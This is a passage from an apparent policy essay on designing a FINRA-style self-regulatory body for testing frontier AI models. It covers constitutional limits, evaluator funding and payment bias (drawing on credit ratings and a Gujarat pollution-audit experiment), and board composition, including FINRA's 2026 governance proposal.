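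Zuckerberg reportedly advised against an industry standards body, and Trump's own view may also have counted against the plan. In mid-September, according to Gadinis, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. If he believes that, he has little reason to create a regulator whose board he can't dismiss.

Conservatives also disagreed about SROs in general. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supported one for AI, arguing that federal rulemaking is too slow for the technology. A year earlier, the Examiner had published an argument for abolishing FINRA and similar bodies as unaccountable.

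An executive order couldn't have created the full scheme anyway. Thomas thinks only legislation could compel membership and make the rules binding. In the meantime, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust liability. The government could then buy AI only from companies that followed approved standards. The antitrust exemption would have dealt with much of the legal risk that the three developers face in setting up a body on their own.

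The administration settled for the voluntary pact of September. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considered it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but thought it left questions unanswered. Many civil-society groups wanted something much stronger. In a letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others asked for compulsory, independent audits and for binding safety standards set by the government, not AI companies. Thomas's design would make the rules binding and require a government agency to approve them, but companies would still help write the first draft. Whether that would satisfy the groups probably depends on how willing the agency would be to reject a draft.

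### Separating standards, equipment and evaluations

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept that a body modelled on FINRA could be reasonable. But they think a majority of independent board members isn't enough to protect it from the companies it oversees, and they propose dividing the work into three parts from the start.

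Neutral experts, with no funding from AI companies, would write the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Developers would help pay for and build the shared testing equipment through an engineering body such as MLCommons. Organisations with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations. For example, RAND, which does classified research for the government, could be paired with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-rights non-profit. Together they could coordinate the evaluators already working in governments, universities and charities.

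The plan also covers access and secrecy, where FINRA offers little guidance. A test of an unreleased model might produce information that is itself a national security asset, which no inspection of a broker has ever done. Under the plan, a small group in the intelligence agencies would share knowledge of threats with the testers but wouldn't write the tests. Ratings would be public, findings would go confidentially to the developer, and classified details would go to people with clearance. Developers' agreements would tie funding to model access for several years, so that a company unhappy with a result couldn't quietly withdraw either.

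This division uses developers' knowledge where it is most useful without letting them define safety. Crash testing divides the work in a similar way. The weak point is the shared tools, because software that developers built could lower the scores on a dangerous-capability test even if nobody intended it. Evaluators would need to be free to inspect and change these tools, and to use others.

Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that anyone can yet certify a model as safe. Benchmarks go out of date, testers often don't report their uncertainty, and a model may change after the test. They propose certifying a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring instead, and labeling early results as provisional. This is close to Google's approach, but different people would decide what counts as a good procedure.

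### Is a FINRA for AI constitutional?

Kevin Frazier, whose 2023 proposal left the consortium's legal form open, has since studied this question. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) reproduces the abstract of the resulting paper. Frazier sees a serious argument for giving private experts substantial authority, because the government has less expertise and moves slowly. But Frazier warns that supporters may be overlooking the constitutional barriers and the repeated failures of earlier schemes.

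The main barrier is the private nondelegation doctrine, which says Congress can't give private parties the power to coerce others without supervising how they use it. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and a majority of miners set working hours for the rest of the industry. Courts have accepted private help with regulation where a public agency makes the final decisions.

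Under Thomas's design for the AI body, no rule would take effect until the supervisor approved it, and the supervisor could also enforce the rules itself. Some courts have suggested that a supervisor must be able to edit a private body's rules as well as reject them, so Thomas would allow it to do both. To keep a politicised supervisor from abusing the power to edit, the law would limit the subjects its edits could cover, require it to give reasons and let courts review disputes.

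Enforcement is harder to fit within the doctrine. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, describes FINRA's attempt to expel a firm, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track procedure. A federal appeals court concluded at an early stage that FINRA probably couldn't do this before the SEC had reviewed the merits, because expulsion could end the firm's business. A private AI body that blocked a model's release would have similar power over a developer. It might therefore have to wait for the supervising agency's review before its decision took effect, which would be a problem if the model posed an immediate danger. It would be legally safer to give the agency the power to stop a release in an emergency.

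Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires people with real executive authority to take office through a process that involves Congress, such as Senate confirmation. FINRA's officials write rules and enforce federal law without going through that process.

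This is an outside group's legal argument, and FINRA and its predecessor have operated for more than 80 years. But it challenges the feature Thomas values most, the independence of the SRO's private board. The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, and by Gadinis's account every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. Thomas therefore relies on a private board whose members only the board itself could remove. Morgan objects to this arrangement because board members would exercise public power without answering to the president. If courts agreed, Congress might have to let the president appoint and dismiss them, and the board would lose most of its protection from politics.

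### Would it stay private and fast?

The Cato Institute's essay also draws on the history of financial regulation. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely free to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, who later chaired the SEC, wanted the government to keep its power in reserve, like a loaded shotgun "behind the door", and hoped it would never need to use it. The Maloney Act extended this approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges. But self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review the self-regulatory bodies' decisions, change their rules and enforce the law directly.

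The essay expects an AI body to go the same way. Under loose government supervision, a private organisation exercises public power without answering to the public, while close supervision brings back, through approvals and appeals, the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. Frazier raised this problem with Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, in a podcast interview (Frazier and Walker (2026), in *Scaling Laws*). Walker agreed that designers should learn from earlier bodies' boards and incentives, but mostly repeated the case for standards that change as fast as the technology, which doesn't explain what would stop the supervisor from taking over.

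The history shows that supervision tends to grow, but not that FINRA is slower than the SEC would be if the SEC had to inspect every broker itself, which is the comparison that matters for AI. The growth in supervision might also be a sensible response to a private body's mistakes, and the Cato Institute accepts that some of it was justified.

The essay's alternative is several smaller private evaluation bodies, each supervised by an agency that already knows the subject. One for hacking might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biology to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models the scheme covered and set minimum requirements for testing. Evaluators could compete to develop better methods, and a model built for one purpose wouldn't have to meet standards designed for another.

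This would suit specialised products better than general models, which might need approval from several bodies. It is also unclear which existing agency would handle the risks of deception or loss of control. Competition between evaluators brings back the risk of a race to the bottom, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues feared. The essay recognises this risk and relies on the federal minimum to contain it, so CAISI would need enough staff to notice when an evaluator was too lenient.

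Gadinis suggests a lighter form of supervision, based on international accounting standards. Professional bodies began writing these in 1973, and the SEC later refused to recognise them until the organisation that set them became more independent of the industry. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the standards board, but has had no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards. An AI version would give governments influence without requiring them to approve every technical change. But it would be much better suited to checking developers' procedures than to testing models, because a standard of this kind doesn't give anyone access to unreleased systems.

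### Financial crises and capture

In *Financial Crises Teach Us*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Steele (2026) reads financial history differently from the Cato Institute, which worries that government control will take over self-regulation. Steele accepts that SROs could do part of the work of regulating AI but insists that they can't do all of it. Steele worries that self-regulation will replace government control, creating a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

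That objection applies more strongly to the developers' unsupervised Standards Authority than to Thomas's plan, in which the agency could act when the SRO didn't. But a supervisor can miss problems too. FINRA and the SEC both failed to uncover Bernard Madoff's fraud before it collapsed in 2008. Two layers of oversight help most when they look for different things and use different information.

Thomas replies that every form of regulation faces the risk of capture. Technology companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and an SRO would move some of that influence into a formal process that the public could see. This is a fair point against the present arrangement, but it is less persuasive against a government agency that publishes its proposals and takes comments, as the car regulator NHTSA does.

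Thomas also expects developers to want rules strictly enforced against their rivals. Each rule burdens some companies more than others, so at least one company would usually gain from enforcement. But as with MLPerf's reviews, rivalry does little to toughen a rule that suits every company. For those rules, Thomas relies on the supervisor's threat to write its own.

The threat works only if developers believe it. An agency as small as CAISI is now would struggle to write a better technical rule than the companies could. Even with a supervised SRO, the government would therefore still have to pay to build a competent testing office, though that office could be smaller than one that did all the work.

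Thomas concedes that Congress could, in theory, create a better government agency by letting it pay market salaries, collect fees from industry and skip the usual rulemaking delays. But Congress has never given a regulator all of these advantages together, while it has repeatedly given them to SROs. That makes an SRO easier to enact, but it doesn't show that an SRO would regulate better.

### What a body that only measures would need

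Much of FINRA's structure exists because FINRA can punish its members. A body that tests AI models and publishes the results could do without disciplinary hearings, fines and the power to expel. It would still need to let developers challenge a faulty test before the score damaged their business, but a technical review by people who hadn't run the test would usually be enough.

The testing body wouldn't need developers as members either. The crash-testing bodies rate cars from companies that have no vote. Compulsory membership ensures that FINRA's rules cover the whole industry, but a testing body could get the same coverage from a law requiring developers to supply their models. An agency would have to enforce that law.

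The supervisor could also be less involved than the SEC is with FINRA, whose rules need SEC approval because they bind firms. A published benchmark doesn't bind anyone, and requiring an agency to approve every new question or scoring method would slow testing and give officials more chances to interfere. The agency could instead check that the body kept its tests secure, treated developers equally and published what it had promised to publish. The Cato Institute notes that voluntary testing protocols and nonbinding evaluations raise different constitutional questions from fines or blocked releases, so a body limited to measuring would be easier to defend in court.

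Some decisions should stay with the government even then. Thomas and the Cato Institute disagree about whether to have one private body or several, but both want a public agency to decide which models the scheme covers. Hassabis would leave that decision to the standards body. Who decides matters little while testing is voluntary, but once a frontier label brings legal duties, whoever sets the threshold decides which companies have them.

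The government agency should also set the pass mark. A private body can report that a model completed seven of ten simulated attacks and explain how reliable that result is. But deciding whether seven is too many to allow a release requires weighing the danger against the model's benefits, and the agency that makes that decision should have to defend it in court.

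## Who pays and what the money does to the results

A body that only measures still needs a lot of money, and the companies it tests are the ones best able to provide it. Developers' money can bias the results it pays for, though it doesn't always. The risk is greatest when the developer chooses the tester, pays it for each job and can take the next job elsewhere. The tester then knows that it may lose a client if it writes a harsh report and may win new ones if it has a reputation for leniency.

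Being paid by the company it tests can bias an AI evaluator's results even without a bribe. The evaluator decides how long to keep trying to make a model misbehave, which of several set-ups to report, and whether to call a weakness serious or moderate. If it settles every doubt in the client's favour, the result can be badly wrong even though no single decision looks dishonest. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud.

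Anthropic and OpenAI are already giving outside evaluators more work, Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Both the Illinois law and Google's plan would have the developer hire its own auditor. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promotes a related model, in which the government sets safety standards and licensed private organisations compete to verify that AI systems meet them. If developers are the customers, this competition invites the race to the bottom that Gruetzemacher and colleagues feared.

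### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages and other loans and sold investors slices of the bundle, called tranches, the safest of which were paid first. The bank selling the tranches usually paid for the rating and could approach more than one agency. Many buyers had little reason to object to a generous rating, because regulators let banks, insurers and pension funds hold highly rated securities on easier terms.

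More than half of the structured finance securities that Moody's rated were AAA. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) reports that Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA. It also found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if banks shopped around and published only the best rating.

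Shopping can't explain most of the collapse, though, because two or three agencies had rated more than 80 percent of the tranches. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, studied a narrower group, the AAA tranches of bundles called collateralised debt obligations. Tranches rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. The agencies had also raised ratings above what their own models supported when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. Requiring a second rating therefore offers little protection if both agencies are afraid of losing the same client.

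Efing compared structured products, controlling for many other influences on credit risk, and found that credit rating agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. The effect was strongest just before the financial crisis and for products backed by the worst loans.

The clearest evidence of how payment itself affects results comes from bond ratings. In 1974 S&P stopped charging investors for its ratings and began charging issuers, as Moody's already did. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after the switch. S&P's ratings had been lower than Moody's. After the switch they rose to match, but only for bonds expected to bring in higher fees or with lower credit quality.

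A higher rating can still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) presents evidence that once agencies charged issuers, their default predictions became more accurate and timely relative to those of agencies that investors paid. Perhaps the new income paid for better analysis. The case against charging issuers is therefore much stronger for the complicated mortgage products than for ordinary corporate bonds.

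*The Credit Ratings Game*, a theoretical model by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, offers a reason for the difference. In the model, agencies inflate ratings more when many investors take them at face value and when getting caught would do the agency little harm. Anyone can check corporate bond ratings against a long record of defaults. AI safety tests are more like ratings of the mortgage products, since few buyers can judge the method and there is hardly any record of harm to check the scores against.

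The ratings had problems besides who paid for them. Benmelech and Dlugosz also blame statistical models that underestimated how many loans would fail together in a national downturn. An agency with independent funding could have made the same mistake.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix payment bias comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants there to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the regulator.

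The scheme's rules required auditors to have technical qualifications and renew their certification every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator disqualify anyone who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

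The researchers took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly moved about half of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 percent of the readings, typically within two weeks.
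- In the second year pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The remaining plants continued to hire and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare how honestly auditors reported under the two systems.

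| | Plant hires and pays | Random assignment, central pay and re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings of airborne particles just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent of the re-checks were over it. Many auditors seem to have written down a number just under the limit (between 75 and 100 percent of it), which was low enough to pass and high enough to be believable.

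The new system, which assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them centrally, cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under the old and new systems at the same time. They reported higher pollution at the plants they audited under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution. The fall came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers give reasons to think those readings were real.

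The worst polluters responded because the regulator was much more likely to punish them. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70 percent of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit. That fell to under 10 percent when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor.

The researchers tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but no randomly chosen group got the other changes without it. The researchers tentatively estimate the extra cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, reports that Gujarat's regulator included random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in its revised scheme of January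 2015.

### What carries over to AI testing

Auditors in the old Gujarat system were accredited, rotated and subject to expulsion, yet 29 percent of readings were false. Accrediting AI auditors would probably disappoint in the same way if developers still chose and paid them. This is a serious problem for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI if its main contribution is a list of approved auditors.

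Random assignment and central payment could carry over to AI testing with little change, but the small number of organisations is a difficulty. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, whereas there are only a few leading AI developers and perhaps a few groups able to test their systems' most dangerous abilities. Choosing at random among three evaluators would still prevent an evaluator's report from affecting its chance of future work, but one or two of the three might have a conflict of interest. An evaluator also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. For AI, a fixed term of two or three years without renewal might be suitable.

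Re-checks are harder to copy in AI testing. The colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same methods, but two honest AI testers can get different scores because they set the model up differently. A second team could rerun the first team's test on the same version of the model with the same settings. This would catch invented or selectively reported results, but not errors from a careless test, because the rerun would repeat them.

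Duflo and colleagues mention an idea from economic theory that might make auditors less careless. Whoever hires the auditor would secretly change something and check whether the auditor reports it. A funder of AI evaluations could plant a known weakness in an openly available model, see which evaluators find it, and base bonuses on the results. Paying evaluators to agree with one another would be a mistake, because it would discourage unusual attacks that might work.

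Gujarat's plants also had much less freedom to refuse than AI developers, who can leave a voluntary scheme. The law required an audit, although roughly 30 percent of the plants in the study didn't submit one in a given year. When reports became honest, only the plants that expected punishment cut their pollution, so more honest AI testing may change little unless customers, insurers or a regulator act on the results.

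### Pooling fees and assigning testers

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that a leading company would pay $10 million to $50 million, in the same range as the fees large American companies pay financial auditors. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and evaluators would rotate after a set period. The plan would also create a protected channel for reporting interference and penalize companies that retaliate.

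One proposal is for the Frontier Model Forum to convene the new body's founding members and supply the first money. This would be quick because the forum already has an AI Safety Fund, but the forum's members are the developers whose systems would be tested. Someone other than the forum would therefore need to control the rules for choosing evaluators before the first payment arrived.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published in September, gives the job to a federal body. The clearinghouse would work in roughly this way:

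1. The government would set minimum standards for AI auditors, and firms that met them would receive accreditation.
2. Developers that opted in would pay fees, which would finance the accredited auditors and help new firms enter the market.
3. The clearinghouse would assign auditors to audits, so that a developer couldn't pick a friendly one.
4. The government would oversee the auditing firms directly.

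The proposal overstates the problem when it says that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they chose, because the American and British government testers also examine models. Its description is accurate for the commercial market. The proposal follows the Gujarat design more closely than any of the plans for a FINRA for AI do.

The scheme's main weakness is that developers can choose whether to join, so a company that dislikes its assigned auditor may threaten to leave. Congress could make membership compulsory.

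The Federation also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Trump v. Slaughter*, have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and that private auditors should therefore do the testing. But a president could still pressure a federal clearinghouse. Assigning auditors by public lottery would make interference with a particular audit easy to spot. The lottery wouldn't stop officials from refusing to accredit an auditor they disliked, so auditors would also need a right of appeal.

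Congress came close to requiring assigned raters in 2010, when the Franken Amendment told the SEC to study a system in which a public body or a self-regulatory organisation would choose who rated structured products. According to Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, the SEC had to adopt the system unless it decided that an alternative would serve the public better. The SEC's December 2012 report set out three options and recommended a roundtable, according to the law firm Orrick. The SEC held the roundtable in 2013 but never introduced assignment. An AI law that leaves the decision to assign testers to a later study could easily have the same result.

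AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. Insurers would have a reason to test honestly, because they would lose their own money if they underestimated a risk. Car insurers fund crash tests for the same reason. Insurers, like auditors, compete for developers' business, but they would lose more than auditors do by being lenient. Someone else would still have to test for harms that don't lead to insurance claims.

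### Who can cut off the money

A tester may be independent of the company it tests but still depend on someone else who dislikes its reports. Who that is varies with the main source of its funding.

| Source of money | Who can cut it off | Example or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriations | Congress, every year | CAISI |
| Fees for each test | The developer being tested | Auditors that developers hire |
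| Voluntary pooled fees | Any developer that leaves | Koivula and Tlaie; Federation of American Scientists |
| Levy on computing providers | Congress by changing the law, or the supervisor by refusing the budget | Thomas |
| Endowed trust | Nobody at first, then the founder when the money runs low | Meta's Oversight Board |
| Philanthropy | Donors, when a grant ends | METR |
| A share of another public body's income | Congress by changing the law, or the agency's own head by not asking for it | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau |

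Thomas would charge the companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to everyone who uses it. Foreign developers whose models run on American computers would then contribute too, and no developer could punish the body by withholding its share. The law would set a minimum and a maximum rate as a percentage of spending on computing. This is the strongest of the industry-funded options, but it only partly separates payers from developers, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing power and also build AI models. The supervisor would also approve the budget each year, so it would need clear limits on when it could refuse.

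Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, is funded by a trust. Meta, then called Facebook, put in $130 million in 2019 and committed another $150 million in 2022. The company can't take the money back if it dislikes a decision, but it can decline to add more. A trust fully protects a tester only if it is large enough to last without new contributions. An AI testing body that spent $100 million a year, drawing 4 percent of its endowment, would need an endowment of $2.5 billion.

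The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows the limits of protecting an agency's income by law. Congress let it draw money from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, up to a fixed limit and without a yearly vote. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024, but in February 2025 the bureau's new acting director, Russell Vought, declined to request the next payment. That July, Congress cut the limit from 12 percent to 6.5 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. The administration then argued that the central bank had no earnings from which the bureau could lawfully draw. Vought asked for money again in January 2026, after a federal judge rejected that argument.

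The funding was meant to keep Congress from underfunding the bureau, but it did little to protect the bureau from a director who didn't want the money. A law for an AI testing body could avoid this problem by making the payment automatic.

Philanthropic funding leaves a tester free of both developers and politicians, and METR has used that freedom well. Koivula and Tlaie consider such funding too unpredictable and too small to support a whole system of evaluators. It also sometimes comes from the industry itself, as the Youth AI Safety Institute's donors include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

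### Tests as a public good

Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that a good benchmark is what economists call a public good, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from benefiting. Researchers, regulators, businesses and the public all learn from the results, but whoever wrote the benchmark pays the experts.

In a simple model of benchmark investment, *B* is how well a benchmark measures what it should, *V(B)* is its value to society, and *C(I)* is the cost of investing *I* in it. Society does best when *I* maximises *V(B)* − *C(I)*. A private producer receives only a fraction α of the value, so it maximises α*V(B)* − *C(I)* and invests too little. Suppose another $1 million of work would produce $5 million of public benefit. A producer that captures a tenth of that benefit would earn only $500,000, so it wouldn't do the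 work.

The shortfall is likely to grow. As models improve, only the hardest questions can still tell them apart, and few people can write those. Esposito and Zhang support this with pay data from micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI work. The premium experts received over their main-job pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. The data show that difficult evaluation work costs more, but they don't measure the cost of a good benchmark.

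Developers sometimes pay for benchmarks, as OpenAI did with the mathematics test FrontierMath. But a company gains most from tests of things its models do well. Esposito and Zhang therefore expect the market to produce too few independent tests and too many that make the companies' models look good.

The argument is weaker for held-out tests, because an organisation that keeps the questions secret can charge developers to take them. Fees that developers can't negotiate could reasonably cover the cost of running a test. Public money or a compulsory levy would do more good if spent on work that private producers neglect, such as writing new questions, building simulated networks and checking whether scores predict real harm. Nguyen and colleagues, who want no industry money behind the definition of "safe", would divide the funding in a similar way.

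### What a hundred engineers would cost

Thomas assumes that a high-quality AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. A testing body with 100 of them would spend $100 million a year on their pay, before buying any computing power. That is ten times CAISI's budget and five times that of the Youth AI Safety Institute. METR's $17 million from the Audacious Project would cover that pay for about two months.

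The UK institute's budget suggests that good testing can cost less. The institute has roughly $80 million a year for all its costs, including more than 100 technical staff, so it must pay most of them far less than $1 million each. Thomas's figure is better read as what it costs to compete directly with developers for the same people. A public body might pay that much for a few specialists and rely on interesting work to attract the rest.

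Even the full $100 million is small compared with what developers spend. Koivula and Tlaie put leading companies' capital spending in mid-2025 at between $19 billion and $100 billion each. The whole bill would be about 0.5 percent of one company's spending at the bottom of that range and 0.1 percent at the top. At their proposed rate of 0.05 percent, raising $100 million would require contributors that together invested $200 billion, the combined spending of two companies at the top of the range. Capital spending is only a rough stand-in for computing costs, since it includes buildings and leaves out much of the computing power that developers rent.

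Computing power, secure facilities and other staff might cost as much again. The bill would then be $200 million, or 0.05 percent of $400 billion. The industry could afford that, but a levy based on its spending would shrink if investment in AI collapsed. Thomas's minimum rate wouldn't prevent this because it is also a percentage. The models already in use would still need testing, so the body should save part of its income in good years and keep at least a year's costs in reserve.

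## Who sits on the board and who does the work

A testing body with secure funding can still favour developers if they control its board or if its engineers hope to work for them. The board mostly affects what the body tests and who runs it, while the engineers affect the scores through many small decisions that the board never sees.

### What a board controls

A board's main powers are to set the budget, appoint the director and approve the list of things to measure. It can use each of these to protect a developer without changing any test results. If it funds tests of scientific knowledge but none of deception, for example, no model will get a bad score for deception. A director who expects the board to dislike conflict may also drop a difficult project without being asked.

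The board may also hear disputes, such as a complaint that the testers ran an outdated version of a model. Technical reviewers should settle most of these. A board member who works for a developer has an interest in the outcome even when the complaint comes from another company, because a competitor's bad score may bring their own company customers.

Governors who meet a few times a year can't check whether an engineer gave a model enough attempts at a task. They also can't obtain a model that its developer refuses to supply. Under Thomas's plan, the board would mostly judge the staff's work, so Thomas wants governors who understand AI but whose main strength is challenging people. They would be more like activist investors than the eminent scientists Hassabis has in mind.

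In the podcast *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), Nguyen argued that a board's make-up hardly matters without independent money, skilled staff and binding access to models, and that it could be settled later. He is right about what a board needs, but leaving its make-up until later seems risky. The first board will hire the director and write the conflict-of-interest rules, and developers who controlled it would have little reason to give up that control.

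### Ways to seat developers

| Arrangement | What developers get | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seat per company | A vote each | Large board, with every company defending its own interests | A possible first stage in Thomas's plan |
| Seats elected by members | Shared representatives | Little different from one seat each if there are few members | Seven of FINRA's industry seats |
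| Minority beside a public majority | Votes without control | Depends on who counts as "public" | FINRA's present board |
| Advisory committee | A regular hearing | The board may have no other source of technical advice | The electricity grid's technical committee |
| No seat | The chance to comment | The board may miss practical problems | Euro NCAP |

Thomas accepts that each founding developer may need its own seat at first, for political reasons, but wants the law to require elections for the industry seats once membership passes a set number. One reason is to limit the board's size. Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors by two or three, so if ten developers had a seat each, the board would also need 12 or 13 independents. With four elected industry governors, the whole board could have 10 or 11 members.

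Elections are also meant to stop a company from pushing through rules that benefit only itself. That works better at FINRA, which has thousands of member firms, than it would among a handful of leading AI developers. If six companies elected four governors, most of the companies would still have an employee on the board. Some developers also own shares in others, as Google does in Anthropic, and might vote together. Thomas relies on the independent majority to outvote such blocs.

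Kat Duffy, one of Klonick's guests, pointed out that a public majority protects the public only if the public governors' interests differ from the industry's. Duffy was thinking of officials from a state that depends on the industry, though FINRA's public governors needn't be officials. Duffy also doubted that American allies would trust a body designed only by the US government and leading US companies. Seats for foreign experts, or for people who defend hospitals and power stations against hackers, would help with this more than another American academic would.

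### FINRA's board and the scandal behind it

FINRA's board has 12 public governors, 10 industry governors and a seat for its chief executive. According to FINRA, a public governor may not have a material business relationship with a broker-dealer or a self-regulatory organisation. Under the rules in FINRA's *Election Notice* (April 2026), member firms elect seven of the ten industry governors: three from small firms, one from a mid-size firm and three from large firms. The board appoints the other three and all the public governors from candidates that a nominating committee puts forward.

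This balance dates from a 1990s scandal. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), owned the Nasdaq stock market and also regulated the dealers who traded on it. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz showed that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, such as 1/8 or 3/8. Avoiding those prices kept the gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, which cost investors money.

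In August 1996 the SEC concluded an enforcement case against NASD. It found that NASD had not properly investigated or enforced some of its rules, and that the dealers had undue influence over its regulatory work (Bureaucracy Times, *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement*, 2026). NASD had to accept 14 undertakings. One required substantial public and non-industry representation in its governance, and another protected an internal audit office that reported to a committee with a non-industry majority.

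On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones on its board. The request is file SR-FINRA-2026-024 on the SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* page, with public comments due by 4 December. FINRA is applying separately for relief from the 1996 undertaking on the board's composition.

Under the proposal, the board would have 13 to 20 members, and industry governors would outnumber public governors by one or two. The smallest board would have seven industry governors, five public governors and the chief executive. The largest would have ten industry governors, nine public governors and the chief executive. Not counting the chief executive, the public share of seats would fall from about 55 percent now to between 42 and 47 percent.

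FINRA argues that it would gain expertise and hear from a wider range of firms. It also points out that NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, that professional staff control enforcement decisions, and that the SEC still supervises it. The sale removed one conflict, since FINRA no longer regulates dealers on a market it owns. But brokers would still govern the organisation that regulates brokers, which is the conflict a public majority is meant to contain.

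The changes to committees may matter as much as the board seats. The industry could hold majorities on the nominating and regulatory policy committees, though the audit committee would keep its public majority. Governors could also serve nine years in a row instead of six. An industry majority on the nominating committee could therefore influence who represents the public on the board for as long as nine years.

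ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA's rulebook revamp takes a beating at House hearing* (2026) quotes an investors' lawyer who had criticized FINRA months earlier. Jennifer Shaw of the Public Investors Advocate Bar Association (PIABA) told Congress in March that FINRA was appeasing the industry. She thought it was trying to survive lawsuits and a conservative plan to fold it into the SEC. PIABA's members earn their living from claims against brokers, so they aren't neutral. Still, her explanation is plausible, and an AI testing body could face the same pressure if developers threatened to leave or lobbied to abolish it.

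The public majority on FINRA's board lasted for decades, but the SEC can let FINRA drop it. If Congress created an AI testing body, it could set the balance of seats by law, so that the body and its supervisor couldn't change it on their own.

### Composition drift

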